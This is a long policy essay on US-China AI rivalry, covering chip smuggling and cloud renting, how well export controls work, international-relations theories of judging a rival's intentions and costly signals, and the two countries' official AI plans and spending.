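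Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators catch, and the total is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Renting was probably a larger source of computing power, and it was mostly legal until November 2026. The South China Morning Post forecast that China would rent computing power abroad equivalent to one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If that is right, Chinese companies rented more computing power in 2026 than Huawei produced. The forecast for 2027 predates the new rule on remote access.

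The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how weak the checks were. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought chips without a license, because it wasn't formally a Chinese company.

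Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. These may have included Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. American rules don't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Jensen Huang briefly lost his job over the affair. He had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after deciding that he posed no security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). He says he never gave her sensitive information and didn't believe she was a spy.

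In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

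Huang didn't say how many chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question. House investigators hadn't gotten an answer either in a closed interview that week. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in a transcript of more than 250 pages. McGuire, who supports strict controls, wants investigators to go through the records of Nvidia and its customers, data center by data center.

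Smuggling undermines one argument on each side. Defenders of the controls can't say that Chinese developers kept the gap between models small under a real blockade. Many of those developers kept using Nvidia's chips by getting them through other routes, which weakens the claim, often made by supporters of sales, that the controls push Chinese developers away from Nvidia.

### Chinese chips in place of Nvidia's

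Huang says that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 percent to 50 percent in the four years to May 2025. In October 2025, he said its share of the market for advanced AI chips was about zero. Huang has an interest in this debate, and his figures leave out chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Even so, Chinese chipmakers have clearly gained customers, as expected under the dependence argument.

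Even with a larger share of the market, those chipmakers may still be unable to meet China's needs. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). At half an H100 each, they would equal about 80,000 H100s, or roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2.

Hart also reports a Chinese government target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, backed by $532 billion of planned investment. If the target counts operations on 16-bit numbers, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 10 million H100s. Nvidia's production in 2026 alone is 6 million chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, for a total of around 15 million H100s.

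Chinese chips can nevertheless train good models. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, trained the earlier GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips, and Brookings judged GLM-5's coding ability similar to that of leading American models. Zhipu had an unusually strong reason to switch, because the United States had put it on the Entity List in January 2025. But one such model doesn't show that China has enough chips to train many models, run thousands of experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users at once.

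RAND's *China’s AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China still produces competitive models because export controls have more effect on a whole industry than on any single training run, for which China can still gather enough chips. RAND also blames American officials for acting late, sometimes months after being warned about a chip. It still concludes that the controls have slowed China substantially.

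The weak response to the H200 complicates the arguments for both selling and restricting chips. By late February 2026, more than two months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia hadn't delivered any. American security reviews were continuing and China hadn't finished its import rules. Hart wrote in September that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even when Washington would license them. Chinese companies were renting similar chips abroad at the time, so a lack of need doesn't explain this well. A better explanation is that Beijing will give up some computing power now to protect its own chipmakers. If so, Washington can't make China very dependent on American chips by offering to sell them, and its restrictions aren't the only reason China is short of chips.

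### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how far China would have advanced in AI if it had been free to buy chips since 2022. A three-month lag might mean that the controls made no difference, that they would have made a large difference if Chinese companies hadn't evaded them, or that they kept China from catching up.

A simple formula separates these explanations. Let *L* be the lag there would be without any controls, *E* the extra lag that fully enforced controls would cause, and *v* the share of that extra lag that evasion removes:

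observed lag = *L* + *E* × (1 − *v*)

The numbers in the table are invented, in months, and all three explanations produce the lag of three months that Raschka found.

| Explanation | *L* | *E* | *v* | Lag now | Lag if evasion stopped | Lag if the controls ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controls had no effect | 3 | 0 | n/a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evasion undid most of their effect | 0 | 12 | 75% | 3 | 12 | 0 |
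| They worked, and China would otherwise be level | 0 | 3 | 0% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Better enforcement would therefore show whether evasion had kept the gap small, and ending the controls would show whether they had any effect. The effects of either change would take time to appear, since developers need months to train a model and can keep using the chips they already have.

Washington has begun something like the first experiment with its November 2026 rule restricting rented chips, which gives data center operators until about mid-February 2027 to get licenses. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a possible lag of up to nine months. If the lag reached nine months and stayed there through several Chinese releases, the evasion explanation would look much stronger. If it were still three months at the end of 2027, defenders of the controls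 would have to explain why closing the main loophole had achieved so little.

The experiment is confounded because, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, American authorities and companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation in the same month. A wider gap could come from the loss of chips or from the loss of American models to copy. Comparing Chinese companies would help to separate the two. If those that had relied on rented chips fell behind while those with large domestic clusters kept up, the loss of chips would be the likelier cause. If both fell behind equally, the loss of distillation would be a better explanation.

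The second experiment would need large, steady sales of H200s, which Beijing has so far discouraged, so there is only indirect evidence. Companies in France, Japan and South Korea can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet none has come as close to the frontier as China's leading developers. That suggests China has the engineers and the money to do even better with more chips, and is some evidence that the controls had an effect. But access to chips doesn't seem to be enough on its own. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, nearly twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford.

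If RAND is right about where the controls do most harm, their effect should show up less in the score of China's best model than in how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run, how often they limit customers' use for lack of capacity, and whether they delay new models for the same reason. A Chinese developer could build a model that matches an American one on every published test and still be able to serve only a fraction of the users who want it.

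## Whether one government can know another's intentions

China's chips are hard to count, and Beijing's plans for them are harder to discover. The five views depend to different degrees on knowing those plans. Someone who plans against capability doesn't need to know them. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the Chinese government's aims must believe that outsiders can discover those aims, and someone who hopes to calm the rivalry must believe that one government can convince another that it is peaceful.

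### Rosato's case for doubt

Sebastian Rosato shares Mearsheimer's pessimism about reading intentions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that governments cannot confidently infer another state's intentions from its domestic character or its behavior. By intentions he means a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He applied the argument to the United States and China in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

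Rosato starts from the fact that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and he rejects each kind that other scholars have proposed.

| Evidence | Why some scholars trust it | Rosato's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A state's goals | A state that only wants security should be peaceful | Goals are hard to identify, and a state may attack a rival to make itself safer |
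| Shared ideology | Governments with the same beliefs should trust each other | Such governments have often fought, and nationalism divides them |
| Democracy | Voters restrain leaders | Leaders control information and can get around the public |
| Arms cuts | A state planning a war would not make them | Great powers rarely make large cuts, which would leave them exposed |
| Defensive weapons | An aggressor would buy other kinds | States can't tell the kinds apart, and great powers need both |
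| Membership of international institutions | Members accept limits on using force | Powerful members break the rules |
| Past conduct | States tend to repeat themselves | Leaders and circumstances change |

Speeches don't reveal much about intentions either, since an aggressor may talk peacefully and a peaceful government may talk tough to deter attack. Like Mearsheimer, Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to know than present ones.

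Rosato's point about security is strong, since a frightened state may start a war it would rather have avoided. His objection to ideology relies on the First World War, in which he says Germany fought four other liberal great powers, but many historians wouldn't call the Kaiser's Germany liberal. He also says that the United Nations has not explicitly required members to renounce force, although its charter requires them to refrain from threatening or using it against other states. His point about penalties is stronger, because the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any against themselves.

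Rosato claims that democracies have been no more peaceful than other states, which counts against Amodei's view that they are less dangerous than the Chinese Communist Party.

The problem of changing plans has come up again in recent arguments about China. In *Correspondence* (August 2026), Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues debate whether official Chinese statements show that Beijing's aims have stayed the same. According to one contribution, even if they have, China has acted more often and accepted more risk as its power has grown. A correct reading of its goals 20 years ago would therefore have poorly predicted its conduct now.

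Rosato concludes that fierce competition between the United States and China is "virtually inevitable" if China completes its rise. In a later book, Rosato finds that governments mistrusted each other even in relationships that supposedly involved trust, including the one between Britain and the United States around 1900. But those two countries did not go to war, and Britain let the United States overtake it. Mistrust may therefore be normal among great powers but not always very dangerous.

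### How sure a government needs to be

In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen responded to Rosato in *International Security*, the journal that had published his article. All four had built theories in which governments can learn something about each other's aims. Glaser and Kydd emphasize what states do, especially with their weapons, while Haas and Owen emphasize ideology and domestic institutions. Haas, for example, found that most American leaders didn't believe Mikhail Gorbachev was sincerely committed to liberalism until he proposed major democratic changes to Soviet institutions.

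Much of this disagreement depends on how sure a government needs to be of its rival's intentions. Rosato shows that confidence is hard to reach, but a government may not need it. In the racing game described earlier, restraint was the better choice once the rival was more than 67 percent likely to show restraint too, and imperfect evidence could make a government that sure. When racing alone was worth almost as much as mutual restraint, the threshold rose to 95 percent, and Rosato's doubts would then matter a great deal. People who expect AI to give one country a decisive lead are closer to the second case, so they have more reason to agree with him.

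Statements sometimes carry information too. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) gives the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who let Russia know in 1876 that Germany would not allow it to crush Austria-Hungary. From then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Such a warning is risky because the other country may respond by looking for new allies, so a government that doesn't mean it has a reason to keep quiet. But Bismarck was telling Russia what Germany would oppose. A government doesn't run that risk by claiming to be peaceful, so an aggressor can easily make the same claim.

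### Kydd's logic of costly signals

Kydd argues that a peaceful government can show its aims by doing something an aggressor wouldn't. In his model, each side either prefers mutual cooperation or would rather exploit the other's trust, and neither knows which kind it faces. A hostile government may cooperate until more is at stake and then cheat. A costly signal is an act that such a government would lose too much by imitating.

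Suppose, using invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 6 to a peaceful government, which could then spend less on arms, and 10 to a hostile one, which could catch its rival off guard. Each will make a concession that it expects to win trust, as long as the trust is worth more to it than what it gives up.

| Concession | Cost to a peaceful government | Cost to a hostile one | Who would make it |
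|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly speech | 0 | 0 | Both |
| A small arms cut | 2 | 4 | Both |
| Giving up the forces needed for an attack | 5 | 12 | Only the peaceful one |
| Giving up nearly all its forces | 9 | 15 | Neither |

Only the third concession separates the two. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), optimists claim that peaceful states can always find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. Judging by the table, whether they can depends on the weapons. If the same forces served for attack and defense, giving them up might cost a peaceful government 12 as well, leaving it no way to show that it was peaceful.

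The table also shows that Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small steps has a drawback, because a hostile government can also take small steps without giving up much.

A signal doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is peaceful. It also thinks a peaceful Chinese government would be 80 percent likely to take some step and a hostile one 20 percent likely. If Beijing takes the step, the chance that it is peaceful becomes:

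(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

That is enough to make restraint worthwhile when the threshold is 67 percent. The estimate would reach 95 percent only if a peaceful government were 19 times as likely as a hostile one to take the step. If both were equally likely to take it, the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Kydd's theory describes how a sensible observer should treat a signal. To find out how real observers treated signals, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She expanded the study in the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014).

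She tested three explanations of how governments judge a rival's long-term aims:

- The capabilities thesis holds that they look at the rival's armed forces, and take a build-up as a sign of hostility.
- The behavior thesis holds that they look at other costly acts, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty.
- Her own selective attention thesis holds that it depends on the observer. Leaders favor vivid evidence, such as a personal meeting, and whatever fits their own theories. Intelligence services favor what they are best at measuring, which is usually weapons.

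The first of her three cases is the administration of Jimmy Carter. Between 1977 and 1980, Carter and his two main advisers interpreted the same Soviet behavior differently. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, decided during 1978 that Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa was part of a larger design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was merely taking opportunities. In February 1978 Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military strength.

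The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 required as great a sacrifice as a government is likely to make. It convinced Carter that Soviet aims were expansionist, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had betrayed the understanding they reached in Vienna six months before. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet aims, but they all based their estimates on Soviet military power. The agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also thought it was more aggressive. George Tenet, a later CIA director, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them."

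The second case covers Ronald Reagan's second term, and the third is Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. In all three, leaders relied on their own theories and personal impressions, while intelligence services relied on military capabilities. The behavior thesis explained leaders' judgments moderately well, since they noticed some acts that involved sacrifice or risk but disagreed about what those acts meant. Civilian leaders did not treat the rival's arsenal as the main evidence of its aims in any of the three cases.

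Yarhi-Milo doesn't ask which observers were right. All of her observers worked for Western democracies, because other governments' records aren't good enough for the same test. She therefore can't show how Chinese leaders judge Washington. The British evidence on intelligence is also weaker than the American, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs had less reason to discuss anything except weapons.

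### Two mistakes

The American agencies' worst mistake in these cases was to infer intent from capability. In 1987 and 1988 Gorbachev accepted larger cuts in medium-range missiles than the United States had to make, announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and proposed competitive elections. In their national intelligence estimates, the agencies called his foreign policy tactical and saw no significant change in Soviet goals. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned that the Soviet Union and its allies might attack Western Europe without provocation.

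The agencies had overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending, which made Moscow look more hostile. Their reasoning was also partly circular, since they used assumptions about Soviet aims to estimate future Soviet forces and then treated those estimates as evidence of Soviet aims. An analyst could make the same mistake about China by assuming that it is racing toward AGI, inferring that it must have hidden data centers, and then citing those data centers as proof that it is racing.

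None of this means that Washington should have ignored the Soviet arsenal, most of which still existed.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, made the opposite mistake. By late 1936 British officials had begun to regard German forces as superior to their own. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." Hitler had assured him that he didn't want the rest of Czechoslovakia, but Germany invaded it six months later.

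Relying on capability alone wouldn't have helped Britain either. In April 1938 its military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after the war actually began. The Foreign Office official Robert Vansittart did better in 1934, when he concluded from Hitler's writings, German propaganda and the militarization of German society that Hitler would soon try to change the borders of Eastern Europe. Some of his best evidence was what the Germans said openly. A strict believer in costly signals would have ignored it, because a government can say such things without meaning them.

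Nevile Henderson, who became Britain's ambassador in Berlin in 1937, named a test of Germany's intentions in advance. He would doubt that Germany had aggressive aims against Britain unless it abandoned the 1935 agreement limiting its navy. Germany abandoned the agreement in April 1939, about four months before the war began. A government that chooses such a test has to consider whether the other side would fail it early enough for the result to be useful.

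### Why AI is hard to inspect

Signals and agreements are most useful when the other side can check them. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that dual-use technology makes checking difficult in two ways. The first is poor distinguishability, which Kot also uses to explain American chip rules. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one use may learn military or commercial secrets about many others.

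Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Agreements are possible if they limit inspections. Example: warships |
| **They are hard to tell apart** | Agreements are possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear material | Agreements nearly always fail. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970 |

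Missile talks show how much it can matter whether governments can tell weapons from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a missile freeze, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft as for missiles. Washington demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets stood on launch pads, and American satellites could see the difference. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspectors. American intelligence reports from the time mention the change in the rockets, but it wasn't the only cause, since relations and satellites had also improved.

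By contrast, three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. Washington later concluded that inspections strict enough to enforce a ban would reveal too many secrets.

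Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst category. But they excluded components such as microprocessors from their study, so their evidence doesn't cover AI chips. Their two scales give different results for chips, data centers and model weights.

| | Distinguishability | Integration | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI chips** | Low. Inspectors can count them, but the same chip does civilian and military work | High, though the price limits who can buy many | How much computing power the owner has |
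| **Data centers** | Low. Satellites show a site's size but not what it is computing, which can change within minutes | High for a cloud provider serving thousands of customers, lower for a site that only trains models | Customers' data, and other military or commercial work |
| **Model weights** | Very low. The same file can answer a shopper's question or help choose a target | Potentially very high, because copies cost almost nothing | Possibly the whole model, if an inspector can copy it |

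Weights are the hardest of the three to control. Inspectors can't steal weights that a developer has already published, but nobody can track the copies.

Chips are the most promising thing to limit because inspectors can count them without knowing what they are for. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly capped the total tonnage of battleships. Intelligence services could check that cap by watching shipyards, but AI chips are small enough to hide, so a limit on them would need inspections or good sales records. It would restrict civilian as well as military AI, which neither government is likely to welcome.

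For technologies in the worst category, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do rather than what they own. The disadvantage is that nobody can respond to a violation until it has happened.

### The agreements of 2026

In 2026 the two governments announced one agreement on AI, and the American side described another. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

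The second followed the November meeting in Shenzhen. The evidence that the two leaders agreed on it comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose wording shifted during a single interview. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." He later said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved."

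The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but under the last, a general could approve an offensive and let AI choose every target in it.

China's account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, but it mentioned no agreement about military decisions. The omission is noticeable, though not a denial, because Xinhua did report that the two sides had agreed to draw up a plan for their wider relationship. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so in their official summaries.

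By Kydd's standard, the November promise reveals almost nothing about either government's intentions. Neither country gave up a weapon or a chip, and a hostile government could make the same promise just as easily. The promise probably changed little for the American military, since a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already called for human judgment over the use of force. Compliance would also be very hard to check. The promise is a rule about behavior, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, but the behavior takes place inside a command center, and an attack that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that AI ordered.

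The promise could still be useful. Neither government wants its own software to start a war, so both have a reason to keep the promise whatever they think of each other. A clear public text would also give officers in both countries something to cite when a commander wanted to remove human approval to save time. The two presidents could publish such a text in Miami, where they expect to meet again in mid-December.

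Setting up the September channel also required very little of either government, but each will be able to see whether the other uses it. China has ignored such channels before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers and Beijing declined. If either government used the new channel to report an embarrassing AI accident that it could have hidden, the report would be a costly signal, though a modest one.

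The summits also gave each president the kind of evidence that Yarhi-Milo found leaders rely on most. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before. Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if that is true, it does not cover their successors, and AI chips and models may outlast both presidencies.

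### Acts that would cost something

Allowing sales of the H200 is the one step Washington has taken that might look like a costly signal of good intentions, since a government determined to hold China back wouldn't sell it powerful chips that can't be recovered. But Beijing can explain the decision without supposing that Washington means well. Nvidia wanted the sales, the US government takes a share of the money, and American officials had talked openly about keeping Chinese developers dependent.

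A better signal would have fewer possible selfish motives and would set back a hostile government more than a peaceful one. The table lists some possible signals of this kind, but neither government has offered any of them.

| Possible signal | What a hostile government would lose | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington caps the chips in its largest data centers and lets Chinese inspectors count them | A chance at a decisive lead | Inspections and measurements of power use | Inspectors might learn secrets or miss other sites |
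| Congress guarantees sales of certain chips to Chinese civilian buyers for ten years | The threat of cutting China off | The law and export records are public | Congress could repeal the law, and the PLA might get the chips |
| Beijing moves landing craft and missiles away from the coast facing Taiwan | The ability to invade quickly | Satellites | It could move them back |
| Beijing ends the intrusions into American power and water networks that US agencies attribute to it | The ability to disrupt those networks in a crisis | Utilities could look for intruders | They might miss hidden access, and Beijing denies the intrusions |

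Two of these have little to do with AI, which may be an advantage. If Washington mainly fears that China would use AI to help it take Taiwan, it would learn more from China moving its landing craft than from a promise about algorithms. Satellites can distinguish landing craft from ferries much more easily than military data centers from civilian ones. But China has practiced carrying military vehicles on civilian ferries, so the distinction between landing craft and ferries is weakening too.

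Signals of American intentions are harder to design because Beijing mainly fears that Washington wants to keep China weak. To show otherwise, Washington would have to let China become stronger, and anyone who judges the threat by China's capabilities would object, however friendly Beijing seemed.

Even a signal that requires a great sacrifice may not persuade everyone. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until late 1987, never accepted that Gorbachev's concessions showed a change in Soviet aims. Reagan did, partly because of a smaller concession. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and in 1987 some of them began to receive exit permits. Issuing the permits was a far smaller sacrifice for Moscow than giving up missiles, but Reagan had asked for the permits himself and could see that Gorbachev had listened.

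## What China and the United States appear to want from AI

Governments hide their plans for using force, but China and the United States have both left a long public record of what they want from AI. The two records can be compared on what official plans call for, where the money goes, what the armed forces buy, and what leaders say about catastrophe. The aims they show often differ within a country, because a ministry, an AI company and an army can want different things from AI.

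### China's three plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's main goal was for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time. Most of the plan concerned research, industry and public services, but its goals also included using AI in military command, war games and weapons.

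In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council didn't define adoption precisely, which leaves officials a lot of room to decide what counts. Ninety percent would be easy to reach if every phone with an AI assistant counted, but very hard if every factory had to use AI agents for real work.

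The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities through 2030, followed in March 2026. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Another contributor, the writer Johanna Costigan, quotes the plan's only mention of AGI, which encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI." The government's annual work report didn't mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but is not staking the country's future on it.

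The first word of the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means "general-purpose", while American definitions usually compare AI with human intelligence. A Chinese official who uses the term may simply mean a system that can do many jobs.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. He pointed out that the 2017 plan and AI Plus both aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reads China's published plans similarly. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative."

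*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues instead that Beijing is pursuing both AI adoption and frontier advances because it expects each to help the other. Widespread use would bring growth and political support, while breakthroughs would give China abilities that no foreign supplier could cut off.

The dispute is largely about how much a few phrases can prove.

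| Wording | What Jamestown takes from it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan: "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | AGI was a research goal from the start | An interest in general methods. The Chinese could also mean general mathematical models for AI |
| Xi Jinping, 2018: scientists should "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers" | Xi's plans presupposed AGI | Ambition in basic research, which most large countries share |
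| Xi, April 2025: "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" | Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable | A wish to beat competitors in AI, whatever kind of AI matters most |
| AI Plus, 2025: "accelerating the construction and application of scientific foundation models" | AGI became part of national planning | A wish for powerful models in science. The line doesn't mention AGI |

Jamestown is inconsistent about the first phrase, treating it as an early reference to AGI but later writing that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Its reading of AI Plus also depends on an inference, since none of the lines it quotes mentions AGI. Readers who expect today's models and agents to develop into AGI will accept that inference more easily.

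Jamestown has better evidence from China's cities and research institutes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and two national ministries, to build agents with people's core mental abilities. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised shared computing power, training data and research money, and called for "exploring new paths toward AGI." The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai have since started their own AGI programs. These efforts show that parts of the Chinese state deliberately fund AGI research, which Chan's short summary leaves out. But Jamestown doesn't give their budgets, so it is hard to tell whether they are central to national strategy or a modest effort alongside it.

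Some of Jamestown's other examples support Costigan's point about translation. In 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held contests for applications of "general artificial intelligence", which drew more than 120 companies and 300 teams. Nobody had AGI to apply in 2023, so the organizers must have meant large models like those already on sale.

Chan's reading has limits too. A government can leave its most sensitive programs out of a published plan, and Chan himself describes China's drive for chip self-sufficiency as "Manhattan Project-like." A country would need the chips whether it wanted to put AI in every factory or train the first AGI.

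The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because "racing to AGI" can mean two things. A government might want its researchers to reach AGI eventually, as many governments want their scientists to make discoveries. Or it might believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, and reorganize its economy to be first. The record at least partly supports the first description of China. Neither Jamestown nor the plans it quotes provide much evidence for the second, which is what American officials usually mean when they warn of a race.

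### "Winning" in the American plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. It quotes the president's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which Chorzempa compares with China's wording. The Chinese Five-Year Plan refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and compares technical problems to fortified positions that China must storm.

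Most of the American plan is less warlike than its title. It directs agencies to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centers, train electricians, encourage open-weight models and sell American AI to allies. It also calls for research on controlling AI and a program to help companies adopt it. The plan doesn't set AGI as a goal.

The American plan is a useful check on how analysts read the Chinese ones. Chan judges Chinese plans by what they tell agencies to do, and the same approach to the American plan would suggest that Washington mostly wants economic growth and exports. Jamestown tends to focus on the most ambitious phrases, which in the American plan would suggest that Washington wants to dominate the world. Analysts should use the same method for both countries, and either method makes them look more alike than their governments admit.

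Chorzempa thinks the two countries differ most in the role of the state, since Washington mainly wants to get out of companies' way while Beijing plans computing networks, a national data market and a chip industry. They also differ in whether their aims depend on other countries falling behind. In its plan, China seeks "self-reliant, controllable" technology, which a country could have without weakening anyone else. The United States seeks unchallenged dominance, which it can have only if no other country does. Jake Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible in 2022, so this kind of aim isn't limited to one American party. But Beijing also describes its aims relative to other countries, as when Xi speaks of winning the advantage.

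Paul Triolo, who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, says the new Five-Year Plan focuses more on security than the last one, which officials drafted before the American chip controls. The language of self-reliance may therefore be partly a response to the controls, although China already had that aim before them.

### Where the money goes

The gap in spending is much larger than the gap in language.

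| Spender | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 | $650 billion |
| Alibaba | More than $53 billion | Three years | About $18 billion |
| China's national venture capital fund | $138 billion | About 20 years | About $7 billion |

The figures come from Chan's testimony, except for the fund's planned lifespan. The four American companies plan to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Even if China's venture fund spent all its money on AI in a single year, that would equal about a fifth of what the four companies together plan to spend in 2026. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites a projection that American spending on AI computing will exceed $2.8 trillion by 2029.

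These totals reflect investors' decisions more than governments' aims. The American companies are spending mostly private money because they expect customers, and their data centers also store photographs and run payrolls. The US government helps with permits and tariffs but doesn't decide how much Microsoft builds. Brookings notes that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack chips and money, so China's lower spending doesn't prove that it wants less from AI.

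After Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would gain permanent power, should have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about not depending on American suppliers in the long run. The decision isn't conclusive, because Beijing may also have feared that Washington would cut off sales again, or counted on companies renting chips abroad. But it is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a slogan, because Beijing gave up chips it could have bought.

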